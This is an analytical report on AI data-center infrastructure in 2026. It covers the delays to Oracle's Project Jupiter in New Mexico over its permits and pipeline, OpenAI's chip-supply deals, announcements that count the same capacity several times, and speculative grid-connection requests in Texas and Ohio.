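Part of the route crosses state trust land managed by New Mexico's elected land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard. She refused permission in March and rejected Energy Transfer's request to reconsider on July 15 (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). According to Stan, she wrote that the line would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and called the burden on the state's water and natural resources "extreme". She also objected to the emissions the gas would produce.

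Her refusals may not be final. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a pipeline company with a federal certificate can go to court to take a right-of-way over state land. Transwestern could also look for a route around the trust land. Both options take time, and going to court depends on FERC's approval.

On August 14, 2026, one day before the pipeline was due to enter service, Transwestern told FERC that service would start on February 1, 2027. It had neither federal approval nor all the land it needed. The August date must have been unachievable for months, so the February date is also open to doubt. In early October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the federal review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). On October 10, less than four months before the new date, Oracle was still waiting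 for the pipeline to be approved.

Even if the pipeline opens on February 1, it will probably have no plant to supply. The air permit is now the more urgent problem because plant construction is on hold until the permit is issued.

### Oracle's force majeure notice

On September 24, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice over possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a company from an obligation it can't meet because of events outside its control. Oracle's shares fell 3 to 4%.

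Oracle has not publicly explained what it wants from the notice. It said that Project Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule" and that the company was "fully committed to New Mexico" (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project.

The Reuters source said that Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances. According to the source, Oracle pays a lower rent during development and a higher one once the campus is complete, and the notice extends the lower-rent period. Blue Owl would still collect the higher rent for as many years as originally planned, but starting later.

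A delay seems likely to cost Blue Owl relatively little. It earns a 9% yield on its equity during development and expects about 11% after completion. If both rates apply to the same $3 billion, a year's delay costs it around $60 million. Oracle, which spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, has far more to lose from late revenue. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said investors were worried that Oracle would have to wait longer to recognize some of the billions of dollars in its order backlog.

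It is unclear whether the claim would hold up. Oracle is blaming events outside its control for the lack of something the contract made its own responsibility, and neither company has published the clause. The notice is still evidence that Oracle thinks a delay is likely enough to protect itself against, though it may also believe that 2028 is achievable. The ban on termination suggests that Jupiter will be late rather than canceled.

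### Gas by truck

In October, Bloomberg reported that Oracle might bring in gas by truck until the pipeline is ready. Gentin (2026) noted in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that Oracle has supplied a data center in Salt Lake City this way for more than a year. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026).

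Oracle could probably afford to truck in the gas. At an illustrative $3 per thousand cubic feet, the pipeline's full 400 million cubic feet a day would cost about $440 million a year, and the same gas would cost about $1.75 billion by truck. Computing equipment for 2.2 GW would cost roughly $84 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, and leaving it idle would cost much more than the extra $1.3 billion a year for trucking.

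The number of deliveries is a bigger obstacle. If a trailer of compressed gas holds half a million cubic feet, the full volume would take 800 loads a day, or about one every two minutes. One of the four buildings would need about 200 loads a day. Trucks could plausibly supply enough gas to start up part of the first building, but probably not enough for the whole campus. They would also replace only the pipeline, so the campus couldn't use the gas until the state grants the air permit and builders install the fuel cells.

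### On-site power in New Mexico and Texas

The developers of the Shackelford County campus in Texas, which is about the same size as Jupiter, were better placed to use on-site gas. They already had a permit for enough gas engines to run the first three buildings when they sought permission for the rest, so they could plan to open those buildings while regulators considered the full plant. Jupiter has no permitted capacity that would let it do the same.

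On-site plants also tend to depend on a single fuel source. A campus on the grid draws on many power stations, so losing one pipeline rarely cuts off its power. Jupiter's design relies on one plant and one 17.77-mile pipeline. The developers could reduce the risk by seeking a permit for a smaller first phase or arranging a backup grid connection, although a connection would bring back some of the wait they were trying to avoid.

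### When the campus might open

| Source | Date | What the date covers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2026 | "On our planned schedule", no date given | Unclear |
| Reuters and Wheatley, September 2026 | 2028 | The campus coming online |
| Epoch AI, updated September 17, 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | About 5.1 million H100-equivalents installed |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 2029 | Completion |

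Some of the disagreement comes from counting different milestones. Oracle's statement refers to a schedule that outsiders cannot see, and it would remain true if Oracle had already moved its internal dates. The 2028 date in press reports is the target Oracle is guarding against missing, and a company might say the campus had come online once one building was working. Epoch AI's projection is for far more working capacity. It was also published a week before news of the force majeure notice, and before the developers asked to postpone the hearing.

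The rest of the disagreement is about power. Crews have already put up buildings and were working on the cooling equipment in October, which suggests 2028, but the power supply suggests a later date. For the whole campus to run by the end of 2028, New Mexico would have to grant the permit, Bloom would have to supply over 2 GW of fuel cells, and Transwestern would have to finish its line, all within about two years. A first building in 2028 still seems plausible, particularly with trucked gas, but 2029 looks more likely for the full campus.

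## The chip-supplier deals of 2025 and the incentives to announce large numbers

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for 26 GW of computing hardware in total. The deals were for chips, which need data centers that someone else builds and powers, such as the Stargate sites. All three deployments were due to begin in the second half of 2026. By November, all three suppliers were shipping the chips, but sales figures suggest that OpenAI had not yet received a full gigawatt from any of them.

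| Supplier | Size | What the companies had signed | Due in the second half of 2026 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | First gigawatt | $30 billion stake in place of the $100 billion plan; chips shipping, OpenAI's share unknown |
| AMD | 6 GW | Definitive agreement | First gigawatt | OpenAI's first racks running |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet for the racks | First racks | Chips shipping |

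### Nvidia: a letter of intent

A letter of intent records what companies plan to do but usually doesn't bind them to do it. In the letter OpenAI (2025) announced on September 22, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", which works out to $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that $26 billion of a gigawatt's cost goes to servers and networks, which Nvidia sells, so Nvidia would have got much of its money back.

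Nvidia and OpenAI expected to settle the details of their deal within weeks. Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that it was still at the letter-of-intent stage, as Roytburg (2025) reported. In early 2026 the planned $100 billion investment became a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The letter had not named any buildings, so the reduction did not require canceling any.

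The promise about the first gigawatt was also loose. OpenAI's summary said it "will be deployed" in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The text below it said only that a first phase was "targeted to come online" by then. Nvidia's version, Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce 'the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History'*, said the first gigawatt would generate its "first tokens" in that period. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces, so a single working rack could arguably qualify.

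Nvidia had almost certainly not delivered the full gigawatt by the end of October. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At $26 billion per gigawatt, that revenue would equip a little under 0.8 GW across all of Nvidia's customers.

### AMD: a contract that pays in shares

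The AMD deal, announced on October 6, was firmer. OpenAI called it a "definitive agreement", the usual term for a binding contract. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, almost a tenth of the company. The first part vests when OpenAI has deployed 1 GW, and the rest as its purchases "scale up to 6 gigawatts", in AMD's words. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI will receive all the shares only if it deploys the full 6 GW and AMD's share price triples.

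The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying AMD's chips and gives outsiders a way to check progress. AMD is a listed company, so it should eventually report the vesting of the first shares in its accounts. That would be better evidence that a gigawatt has been deployed than most of what companies say about their data centers.

AMD seems to have kept to its schedule for the first racks. In July 2026, it said Helios, its new rack-sized AI system, was in full production and would ship by the end of September (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). In November, chief executive Lisa Su named OpenAI among five customers that had brought their first Helios racks online (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026).

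A full gigawatt for OpenAI by the end of 2026 looks out of reach, though. AMD's data-center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, and less than half of it came from AI chips. That follows from Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), which reports that AI revenue will overtake server processors only in the fourth quarter. AMD also expects its total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion to about $17 billion in that quarter. Suppose that AI chips account for all of the increase:

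Third quarter: less than $4.25 billion
Fourth quarter: less than $4.25 billion + $3.6 billion = $7.85 billion
Both quarters: less than about $12 billion

At $26 billion per gigawatt, $12 billion would equip less than half a gigawatt. AMD may earn much less than that per gigawatt, since other companies build many of the racks. But even at half that amount, all of AMD's customers combined would get only about 0.9 GW. OpenAI's first gigawatt is therefore more likely to arrive in 2027, when AMD's customers together plan to deploy roughly 3 GW.

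### Broadcom: chips that may arrive before the buildings

OpenAI designed its own chip with Broadcom. In October 2025, the two companies announced a 10 GW plan, which they planned to finish by the end of 2029. They already had agreements to develop and supply the chip, but the racks were covered only by a term sheet, an outline that normally comes before a contract.

OpenAI unveiled the chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026 and said it would deploy the chip "at gigawatt scale with data center partners". The first deployment was planned for the end of the year, according to Yicai's *OpenAI发布首款定制AI推理芯片，披露多代计算平台计划* (2026). Broadcom was shipping the chip by early September, according to Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

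Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship "significantly more" AI chips than it was forecasting, but he was unsure whether customers would deploy them "on a timely basis", since memory shortages and late buildings could hold them up. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips to its large AI customers over two years, but Tan said the 30 GW of capacity linked to those sales would not necessarily all be deployed in that time. A supplier can therefore meet its sales forecast while the capacity it announced is still months or years from operating.

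Financing is also at an early stage. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. By September, it had reported closing one tranche, $35 billion for one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity.

### The same gigawatt in several announcements

A data center needs a site, an operator and chips, and a different company may announce each of them. In Shackelford County, Vantage has announced a campus with 1.4 GW of IT power. Oracle will use it to supply OpenAI under a cloud contract, and OpenAI counts the capacity toward Stargate. If the site is filled with Nvidia's chips, as Epoch AI expects, the companies could also count it toward Nvidia's 10 GW. Anyone adding up the announcements would then count the same buildings three or four times.

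The campus in Pike County, Ohio, shows this most clearly, because the partners published their figures separately.

| Date (2026) | Who announced it | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| March | US Department of Energy | A 10 GW data center, with up to 10 GW of new generation |
| August | OpenAI | A lease on about 8 GW of IT power |
| August | Nvidia | Support for 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option on another 3.75 GW |

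The March figure comes from Newsday (2026) and the last from Nvidia (2026). The 10 GW, 8 GW and 4.25 GW figures add up to more than 22 GW of data-center capacity, or 26 GW if Nvidia uses its 3.75 GW option, but they all describe one campus. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) gives all four figures in two consecutive sentences about the same project. The 10 GW and 8 GW figures are also consistent if the larger one is facility power, since the ratio between them is 1.25.

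Dollar figures can be overstated in the same way. A Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), said Nvidia had "agreed to spend as much as $105 billion" on the campus. But the $105 billion is the limit of a guarantee, and Nvidia may never pay any of it. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy, the owner, must then try to find another tenant at the same rent and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. Nvidia has committed to invest only $1.5 billion, in SB Energy itself.

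At least some of the capacity in the chip deals is additional to OpenAI's named American sites. Those sites come to about 22 GW of facility power. The Ohio campus will host only Nvidia hardware, which leaves about 12 GW elsewhere. AMD's 6 GW and Broadcom's 10 GW would not fit in the remaining sites even if none of them held Nvidia chips, and Abilene is already full of Nvidia chips. Some of the AMD and Broadcom chips must be meant for cloud companies' data centers or for sites that OpenAI has not announced. Su said in November that AMD knew which data centers its 2027 chips were going to, so part of this capacity may already be assigned to sites that are not public.

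Overlapping announcements also make delays harder to count. In December 2025, Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). One late building can put a site, a cloud contract and a chip order behind schedule, and this can be mistakenly counted as three separate shortfalls.

### Who gains from a large number

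A developer without a tenant announces a project largely to advertise it. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), describes a Texas campus of up to 400 MW that APR Energy announced in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026. APR was still looking for developers, cloud companies and AI firms to join the project. A year later, SemiAnalysis had seen no further news of it. Lenders want to see a tenant and tenants want to see a funded project, so a developer with neither has good reason to make the project look large and imminent. Some developers also file power requests for the same project with several utilities.

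Landowners have a similar motive. Some companies now sell or lease land with a grid connection, or the prospect of one, and a buyer will presumably pay more for the site of a future gigawatt campus than for ordinary undeveloped land. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that both landowners and developers were announcing projects based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders.

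AI companies can use large orders as a bargaining tool. OpenAI reached deals with three competing suppliers within about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the AMD chips would come on top of growing purchases from Nvidia. AMD, which was far behind Nvidia in AI chips, offered nearly a tenth of its shares in return for a large order. Announcing a large number also lets OpenAI signal to investors that it expects to have enough computing power to keep growing.

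Large announcements give suppliers evidence of future demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the 2025 plan "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history" when it was still only a letter of intent. In Ohio, each generation of Nvidia chips installed could bring the company $150–200 billion, according to ChannelLife. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes land, power and buildings as resources to secure "exclusively for NVIDIA AI factories", which also keeps them from AMD and Broadcom.

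But a listed supplier is more careful when it forecasts its own revenue. Investors will compare Tan's $350 billion forecast with Broadcom's results, whereas nobody can check an end-of-decade gigawatt target for years. Suppliers' sales forecasts are probably a better guide to the next year or two than the gigawatts in their press releases, though they measure chips shipped and give little indication of when those chips will run.

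Public officials benefit from announcing jobs and investment. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at a groundbreaking for the Ohio campus in March 2026, five months before OpenAI signed its lease. OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. A politician can cite the 35,000 figure immediately and may have left office by 2032, when construction is due to end. Governments in Europe and the Gulf have also made pledges.

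### Data City and the cost of an announcement

A company called Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas that would have over four times the planned facility power of Abilene, and said that the first 300 MW would open in 2026. By June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no news of the project since its announcement and no sign of work in satellite images, and the company's website had little content besides a contact button.

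At Cleanview's typical cost for a powered shell, the buildings for the first 300 MW alone would cost about $3 billion. Energy Abundance could announce them without spending any of that. It may have made progress that satellite images would not show, such as options on land or talks with lenders, but a site with no visible work in June could not realistically have 300 MW running by December.

Knuhtsen and colleagues have a commercial interest, because SemiAnalysis sells a tracker that competes with counts based on announcements. They also chose their examples to support their argument. Broader figures from GlobalData, an analytics company, suggest that stalled projects are common. As of June 2026, 526 of the 583 data-center projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction, and GlobalData rated only 31 of the 526 as highly likely to do so. Most of the others may be too recent to have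 started. That less plausibly explains the 149 projects announced in 2023 that had still not begun construction, though GlobalData does not say how many projects were announced that year in total.

### When early announcements work, and when builders stay silent

An announcement made too early can still lead to a real project. In February 2025, Cloudburst, another developer, announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with 50 MW due by the third quarter of 2026. Cloudburst lacked many of the necessary approvals, and the date was unrealistic. It still broke ground in November 2025, and in April 2026 the county approved the project, which will cost over $10 billion. Work on the first building's shell had not started by June, so the first phase will be late, but Cloudburst is much further along than Energy Abundance. In February 2025, it would have been hard to distinguish the two projects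 by their press releases.

The Ohio campus also attracted its main backers after the government announced it. Within five months it had a tenant for 8 GW and a guarantee from Nvidia that should make borrowing easier. It is hard to know how much the publicity helped, since the partners may already have been negotiating in March. Still, a project of that size needs a utility, a county, lenders and a chip supplier to commit at around the same time, and each is more likely to commit if it believes the others will.

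Companies that can pay for their own data centers and fill them with their own work need publicity less, and it can hurt them by raising the price of neighboring land and giving opponents time to organize. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a formal vote, because a public rejection would give opponents elsewhere a precedent to cite. Hyperscalers hold land in several places and often drop a site without saying so. Companies also build some capacity without announcing it. Public lists therefore tend to include too many projects from developers who still need a tenant or a lender, and too few from the companies best able to build.

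## Connection queues in Texas and Ohio: duplicate and speculative requests

Applying for grid power commits a developer to more than a press release does, but often only slightly more. By June 2026, large electricity users had asked to connect about 474 GW to the main Texas grid, around 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). The grid has never had to supply more than about 91 GW at once. Its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), acknowledges that "not all connection requests result in built projects".

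Some of the excess comes from duplicate requests, where a developer applies in several places for a project it will build only once. The rest is largely speculative, from applicants who lack the land, money or customer to build anywhere. Both inflate the queue, but they affect a forecast differently because a developer who withdraws a duplicate usually still builds the project elsewhere.

### What a request costs

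Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law on large electricity users, set a minimum fee of $100,000 for the first grid study, according to Compute Law Blog. Before the detailed study, the developer must also sign an agreement with the local utility and show that it controls the site. The state's proposed rule would accept a deed, a lease of at least five years, or an option to buy or lease. An option usually costs a small fraction of the land's price, so a developer can control several sites without owning any.

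Most projects that wanted a place in the first joint study of the Texas grid also had to post $50,000 of security per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Butler Snow's *Recent developments in Texas data center interconnections*. That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt campus, whose powered shell would cost around $10 billion. Posting security is cheaper than paying a fee of the same size because a developer can use a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer defaults. Unless it defaults, the developer pays only the bank's charges.

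At these prices, it makes sense to apply in several places. Suppose a developer wants one 1 GW campus and thinks each suitable site has a 30% chance of getting power in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one site succeeds is:

1 request: 30%
3 requests: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%
4 requests: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The fourth request adds about 10 percentage points to the developer's chance of getting a site with power. If the request costs only the $100,000 fee, it is worth making as long as such a site is worth more than about $1 million to the developer. If the developer must also hold a $50 million letter of credit for a year, at an illustrative charge of 2%, the request costs $1.1 million and the break-even value rises to about $11 million, which is still very little for a campus of this size. In practice the sites' chances are not independent, since a national shortage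 of transformers would hurt them all, but a fourth request would probably still be worth making. Security deters duplicates mainly when a developer would forfeit it by withdrawing or can't find a bank to provide it.

*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim et al., 2026) calls this behavior "rational risk management" and argues that planners who count each request as a separate project will overestimate demand and buy too much generating capacity. It compares data-center developers with wind, solar and storage developers, who also enter several queues and have historically completed less than a quarter of the projects in them. The incentives make duplication very likely, but the comparison with power plants can't show how common it is among data centers.

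### What a low completion rate can hide

Suppose developers want ten sites of 1 GW each, file four requests for each one, and eventually build eight:

Power requested: 10 × 4 × 1 GW = 40 GW
Power built: 8 × 1 GW = 8 GW
Share of requested power that appears: 8 ÷ 40 = 20%

Only two of the ten projects failed, yet 80% of the requested capacity was never built. Taking the remaining 20% as the success rate for projects would underestimate it by a factor of four. But the result would also be 20% if every developer filed once and only a fifth of the projects succeeded. The queue total and the amount built are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the cases apart.

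To tell duplicate requests from speculative ones, a forecaster has to know which requests belong to the same project. Outsiders generally can't find this out in Texas. The rules there call for ERCOT to publish the queue only as aggregate megawatts, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a compilation of ERCOT's slides.

Two more things lower the share that appears. If speculators add another 10 GW to the example, the same 8 GW is only 16% of the requests. And a finished data center may draw less than its developer asked for. If the eight sites draw half of what they requested, the share in the original example falls to 10%:

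80% built × 50% of requested power used ÷ 4 requests per site = 10%

Duplicates are harder to find when the developer files in several states. ERCOT could in principle find four requests for the same project in Texas and remove three. But if the developer files one each in Texas, Ohio, Indiana and Georgia, no single queue contains a duplicate, and the four queues together still count the project four times. Adding up queues across the country therefore makes the problem worse.

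### The Texas queue

The power requested in the Texas queue grew about twelvefold between September 2022 and June 2026. The figures for 2024 and 2025 below come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the April 2026 figure from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Date | Large-load requests (GW) |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 |
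| End of 2024 | 63 |
| November 2025 | 226 |
| April 2026 | 446 |
| June 2026 | 474 |
| July 28, 2026 | 498 |

The July figure is the sum of the categories in a breakdown that ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, gave the state Senate. Demand on the grid reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, up from a previous record of about 85 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). The queue grew far more quickly than demand.

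Some of the jump in early 2026 came from the way ERCOT processes applications. In March, it added 137 newly received submissions totaling about 140 GW, according to LLI Radar. These may have reached the utilities over a longer period, so the increase doesn't show that developers planned 140 GW of new data centers that month.

ERCOT's April report, *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), also divided the queue by stage. "Observed energized" projects are fully operational, and ERCOT counts them by the highest demand they have reached.

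| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's requirements, not yet approved to energize | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Only about 9 GW, or 2% of the queue, had permission to draw power. Most of the requests were less than 18 months old and some of the power was not due until 2033, so the 2% is not a completion rate. The 72% of the queue without studies is better evidence that the queue is inflated, although new projects also start out without them.

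SemiAnalysis has estimated phantom demand at 311 GW, which nobody can measure directly because it depends on judging which developers will eventually build. The estimate is close to the 321 GW without studies, but they measure different things because some unstudied projects will go ahead and some studied ones will fail. Even if the estimate is right, subtracting it from the April total leaves about 135 GW, roughly one and a half times the most the grid has ever supplied.

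Power producers have also become more skeptical. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, a large electricity generator, as saying that queues were overstated "especially in ERCOT, driven by speculation from developers". His remark is more credible because generators usually benefit when investors expect demand to rise. But Vistra's existing plants could earn less if inflated forecasts led competitors to build too many new ones.

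### How Texas chooses which requests to study

Utilities used to study each large request separately. That process could handle 40 to 50 large loads, according to Compute Law Blog, and there are now hundreds. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* describes delays and uncertainty for developers, and a process too slow for engineers working out the combined effect on the grid. On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved Batch Zero, a study that assesses loads of at least 75 MW together.

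Batch Zero puts eligible projects into two groups. ERCOT treats the most advanced ones as "base load", meaning the study takes their demand as given. The others are "studied" loads, and ERCOT will allocate them whatever capacity the grid can spare in each year from 2028 to 2032. To qualify, a project needed an existing grid study. Most also had to submit a dynamic model, which simulates how a site's demand would respond to grid disturbances. Vegas's preliminary figures from July 28 show how many projects qualified.

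| Status | Projects | GW | Average size (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 0.87 |
| Excluded: no dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 0.90 |
| Eligible, group not yet decided | 49 | 25 | 0.51 |
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 0.43 |

These two requirements excluded 294 GW, or 59% of the power in the queue. Some of it surely came from applicants with no serious plans, but other projects had started too late to finish a study. Applications for the next batch should open in summer 2027, according to an ERCOT press release. Some developers cared enough about their projects to ask for an exception. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that it received 41 such requests in July, that 21 were for waivers of the study requirement, and that it did not plan to advance any of those 21.

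Projects without a qualifying study were on average twice as large as those eligible as base load. Speculation could explain this, since a developer without a customer can request a gigawatt instead of half of one at little extra cost. Another possible explanation is that AI campuses have become larger, which would make newer requests bigger even if all of them were real. The studied loads fit the second explanation better, because they had completed studies and were just as large as the projects without a qualifying study.

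Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, submitted far less load for study than it had in its queue. By September 30, it had 795 large-load requests, with 293 GW for data centers and 19 GW for industry. Utility Dive reported that Oncor had earlier given ERCOT a qualifying load forecast of about 127 GW. Oncor then submitted 45 GW to Batch Zero, about 14% of the power in its September queue. ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW of this as base load, including 10 GW already energized, and the other 21 GW as studied load. The 45 GW still exceeds the record peak load on Oncor's system, 33.3 GW.

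### The audit of Batch Zero

Most of the original test for base load relied on the developers' word. A developer whose project was not yet energized could qualify by attesting that it had ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed a construction contractor and confirmed who would use the power. It also had to document its control of the site, and the utility confirmed the security. ERCOT had planned to check a sample of these claims afterward.

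On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center in the process before letting it proceed. ERCOT said it would ask for information on every large load in Batch Zero that was not yet energized. Acceptable evidence includes purchase orders, delivery schedules, contracts with customers and bank statements. ERCOT will also inspect some sites and requires developers to disclose any "substantially similar" connection requests. This disclosure is the most direct check for duplicates, since a well-funded developer could pass every other check with the same project at two sites.

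According to Nexithon Technologies, all 245 projects of at least 75 MW, representing about 166 GW, responded to the audit, so ERCOT disqualified none of them for failing to reply. But many developers cannot yet prove what they attested. ERCOT sent further questions to 80% of the developers it has reviewed. Common problems included missing proof of site control, unclear links between affiliated companies, unproven equipment orders and doubts about how much security developers had posted.

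Developers of real projects also make paperwork mistakes, so that 80% is not the share of fake projects. When ERCOT reviewed 290 dynamic models in August, only about 18% were acceptable at first. A developer that has bought transformers will probably fix an incomplete form, but one that attested to an order it never placed will struggle to produce an invoice. ERCOT is due to report on December 10 how many projects passed.

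Small projects can also avoid some of the scrutiny. Batch Zero covers only loads of 75 MW or more, and ERCOT worries that medium-sized loads could take up capacity it has already assigned to base load, according to Nexithon Technologies. In late October, ERCOT sent utilities 132 requests for information about loads of 10 to 75 MW. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) found that thresholds varied between 10 and 75 MW across eleven utilities and grid operators, so their queues may not cover the same kinds of projects.

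The checks also delay real projects. While the audit continues, ERCOT has stopped approving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines to energize. In August, it counted 17 projects that needed only this approval and could have received it by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand will reach 6.6 GW over five years. These projects are among the most advanced in the state, so the pause affects them before speculative projects, which have nothing ready to energize.

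The research firm BloombergNEF warned of a much larger effect. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. The 49.8 GW is more than seven times the power of the 17 finished projects, so it must include many projects that are further from opening. Projects that were not going to energize until 2028 might lose no time if ERCOT finishes on schedule. ERCOT also asked to let base-load projects with planned dates in the first half of 2027 continue through a required stability study during the audit, which would protect up to 8.8 GW from losing those dates automatically.

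A project that passes the audit may still not go ahead. ERCOT is due to deliver the study results by April 9, 2027, and developers currently have until June 2027 to post security and prove that they control their sites. Some will drop out after learning how much power they can have and when, because it comes too late or costs too much. The size of the queue may then become a better guide to what developers will build.

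### How ERCOT turns requests into a forecast

In April 2026, ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast of 278 GW of peak demand in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. The 2032 figure is about four times the grid's record demand. Both figures assume approval of every project application, according to 660 AM The Answer's *ERCOT reports highlight energy demands on state grid*. Utility Dive reported that an ERCOT official had already told ERCOT's board that the operator did not expect all the requests to materialize.

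In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT lowered the 2031 peak implied by the utilities' figures from about 218 GW to about 145 GW. It assumed that new large loads would start 180 days late and that data centers would draw about half the power they had requested. It further discounted requests backed by a letter from a utility executive but no signed contract.

The assumption about power use came from comparing the demand of completed data centers with what their developers had requested. It therefore corrects for developers requesting too much power, but not for duplicate requests or failed projects, which have no demand to measure. In the earlier example, halving the 40 GW of requests would give a forecast of 20 GW, although the eight completed sites draw only 4 GW. Assuming that sites use half the power requested may also be too low for AI campuses, whose operators have more reason to run their expensive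 chips around the clock than the companies in older data centers had to run theirs.

Senate Bill 6 required the commission to set standard criteria for large-load forecasts. The state finished that rulemaking in February 2026, and ERCOT has until December 2027 to implement the requirements, according to its *89th Legislative Session* (2026) status list. ERCOT has recommended delaying its next long-term forecast until it has verified the base loads in Batch Zero. It expects the delay to make the forecast more accurate, which is probably right for the next two or three years. The verified projects are a weaker guide to 2032, because developers have not yet proposed some of the data centers that could be running by then.

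### AEP Ohio's halt and its tariff

In March 2023, AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped signing new agreements with data centers in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not carry all the power that companies wanted. Requests kept arriving and eventually reached about 30 GW.

In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special tariff for new data centers larger than 25 MW. Customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. They must also show that they can pay, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. The commission told AEP Ohio to end its halt on new data-center connections once the tariff was in place. Press reports later that year put the remaining requests at about 13 GW, down 57%.

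The Ohio tariff makes an oversized request much more expensive than a refundable deposit does. A data center that signs up for 1 GW but uses only 500 MW after its ramp-up period still has to pay for 850 MW. At an illustrative delivery charge of $100 per kilowatt a year, the 350 MW it pays for but doesn't use would cost $35 million a year, compared with about $1 million a year for the letter of credit in the Texas example.

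The drop shows that many developers would not accept the new terms. Some probably had no customer. Others may have chosen another place where they had applied, or cut their requests to what they expected to use. If duplicates within AEP Ohio's territory explained the whole drop, developers would have filed an average of about 2.3 requests for each one that remained (30 ÷ 13). The true average must be lower if any of the other explanations contributed.

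A smaller company with a real project may also have been unable to meet the financial requirements. A hyperscaler can offer guarantees for several sites and abandon all but one, while a new developer with land, permits and an interested tenant may not be able to finance its only site. Financial tests therefore select partly for wealth as well as serious intent. This may still improve a forecast, because a poorly funded project is less likely to be built. But some of the missing 17 GW could have become working data centers under easier terms.

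The two totals may not be fully comparable. The 30 GW included early inquiries developers made during the halt, when they could not sign an agreement, while the 13 GW came from developers who knew what a connection would cost. A company could also leave the queue and build its own gas plant in Ohio, or move the project to another state. The best test would be to track the withdrawn projects by name and see how many appeared elsewhere, but outsiders rarely have the names.

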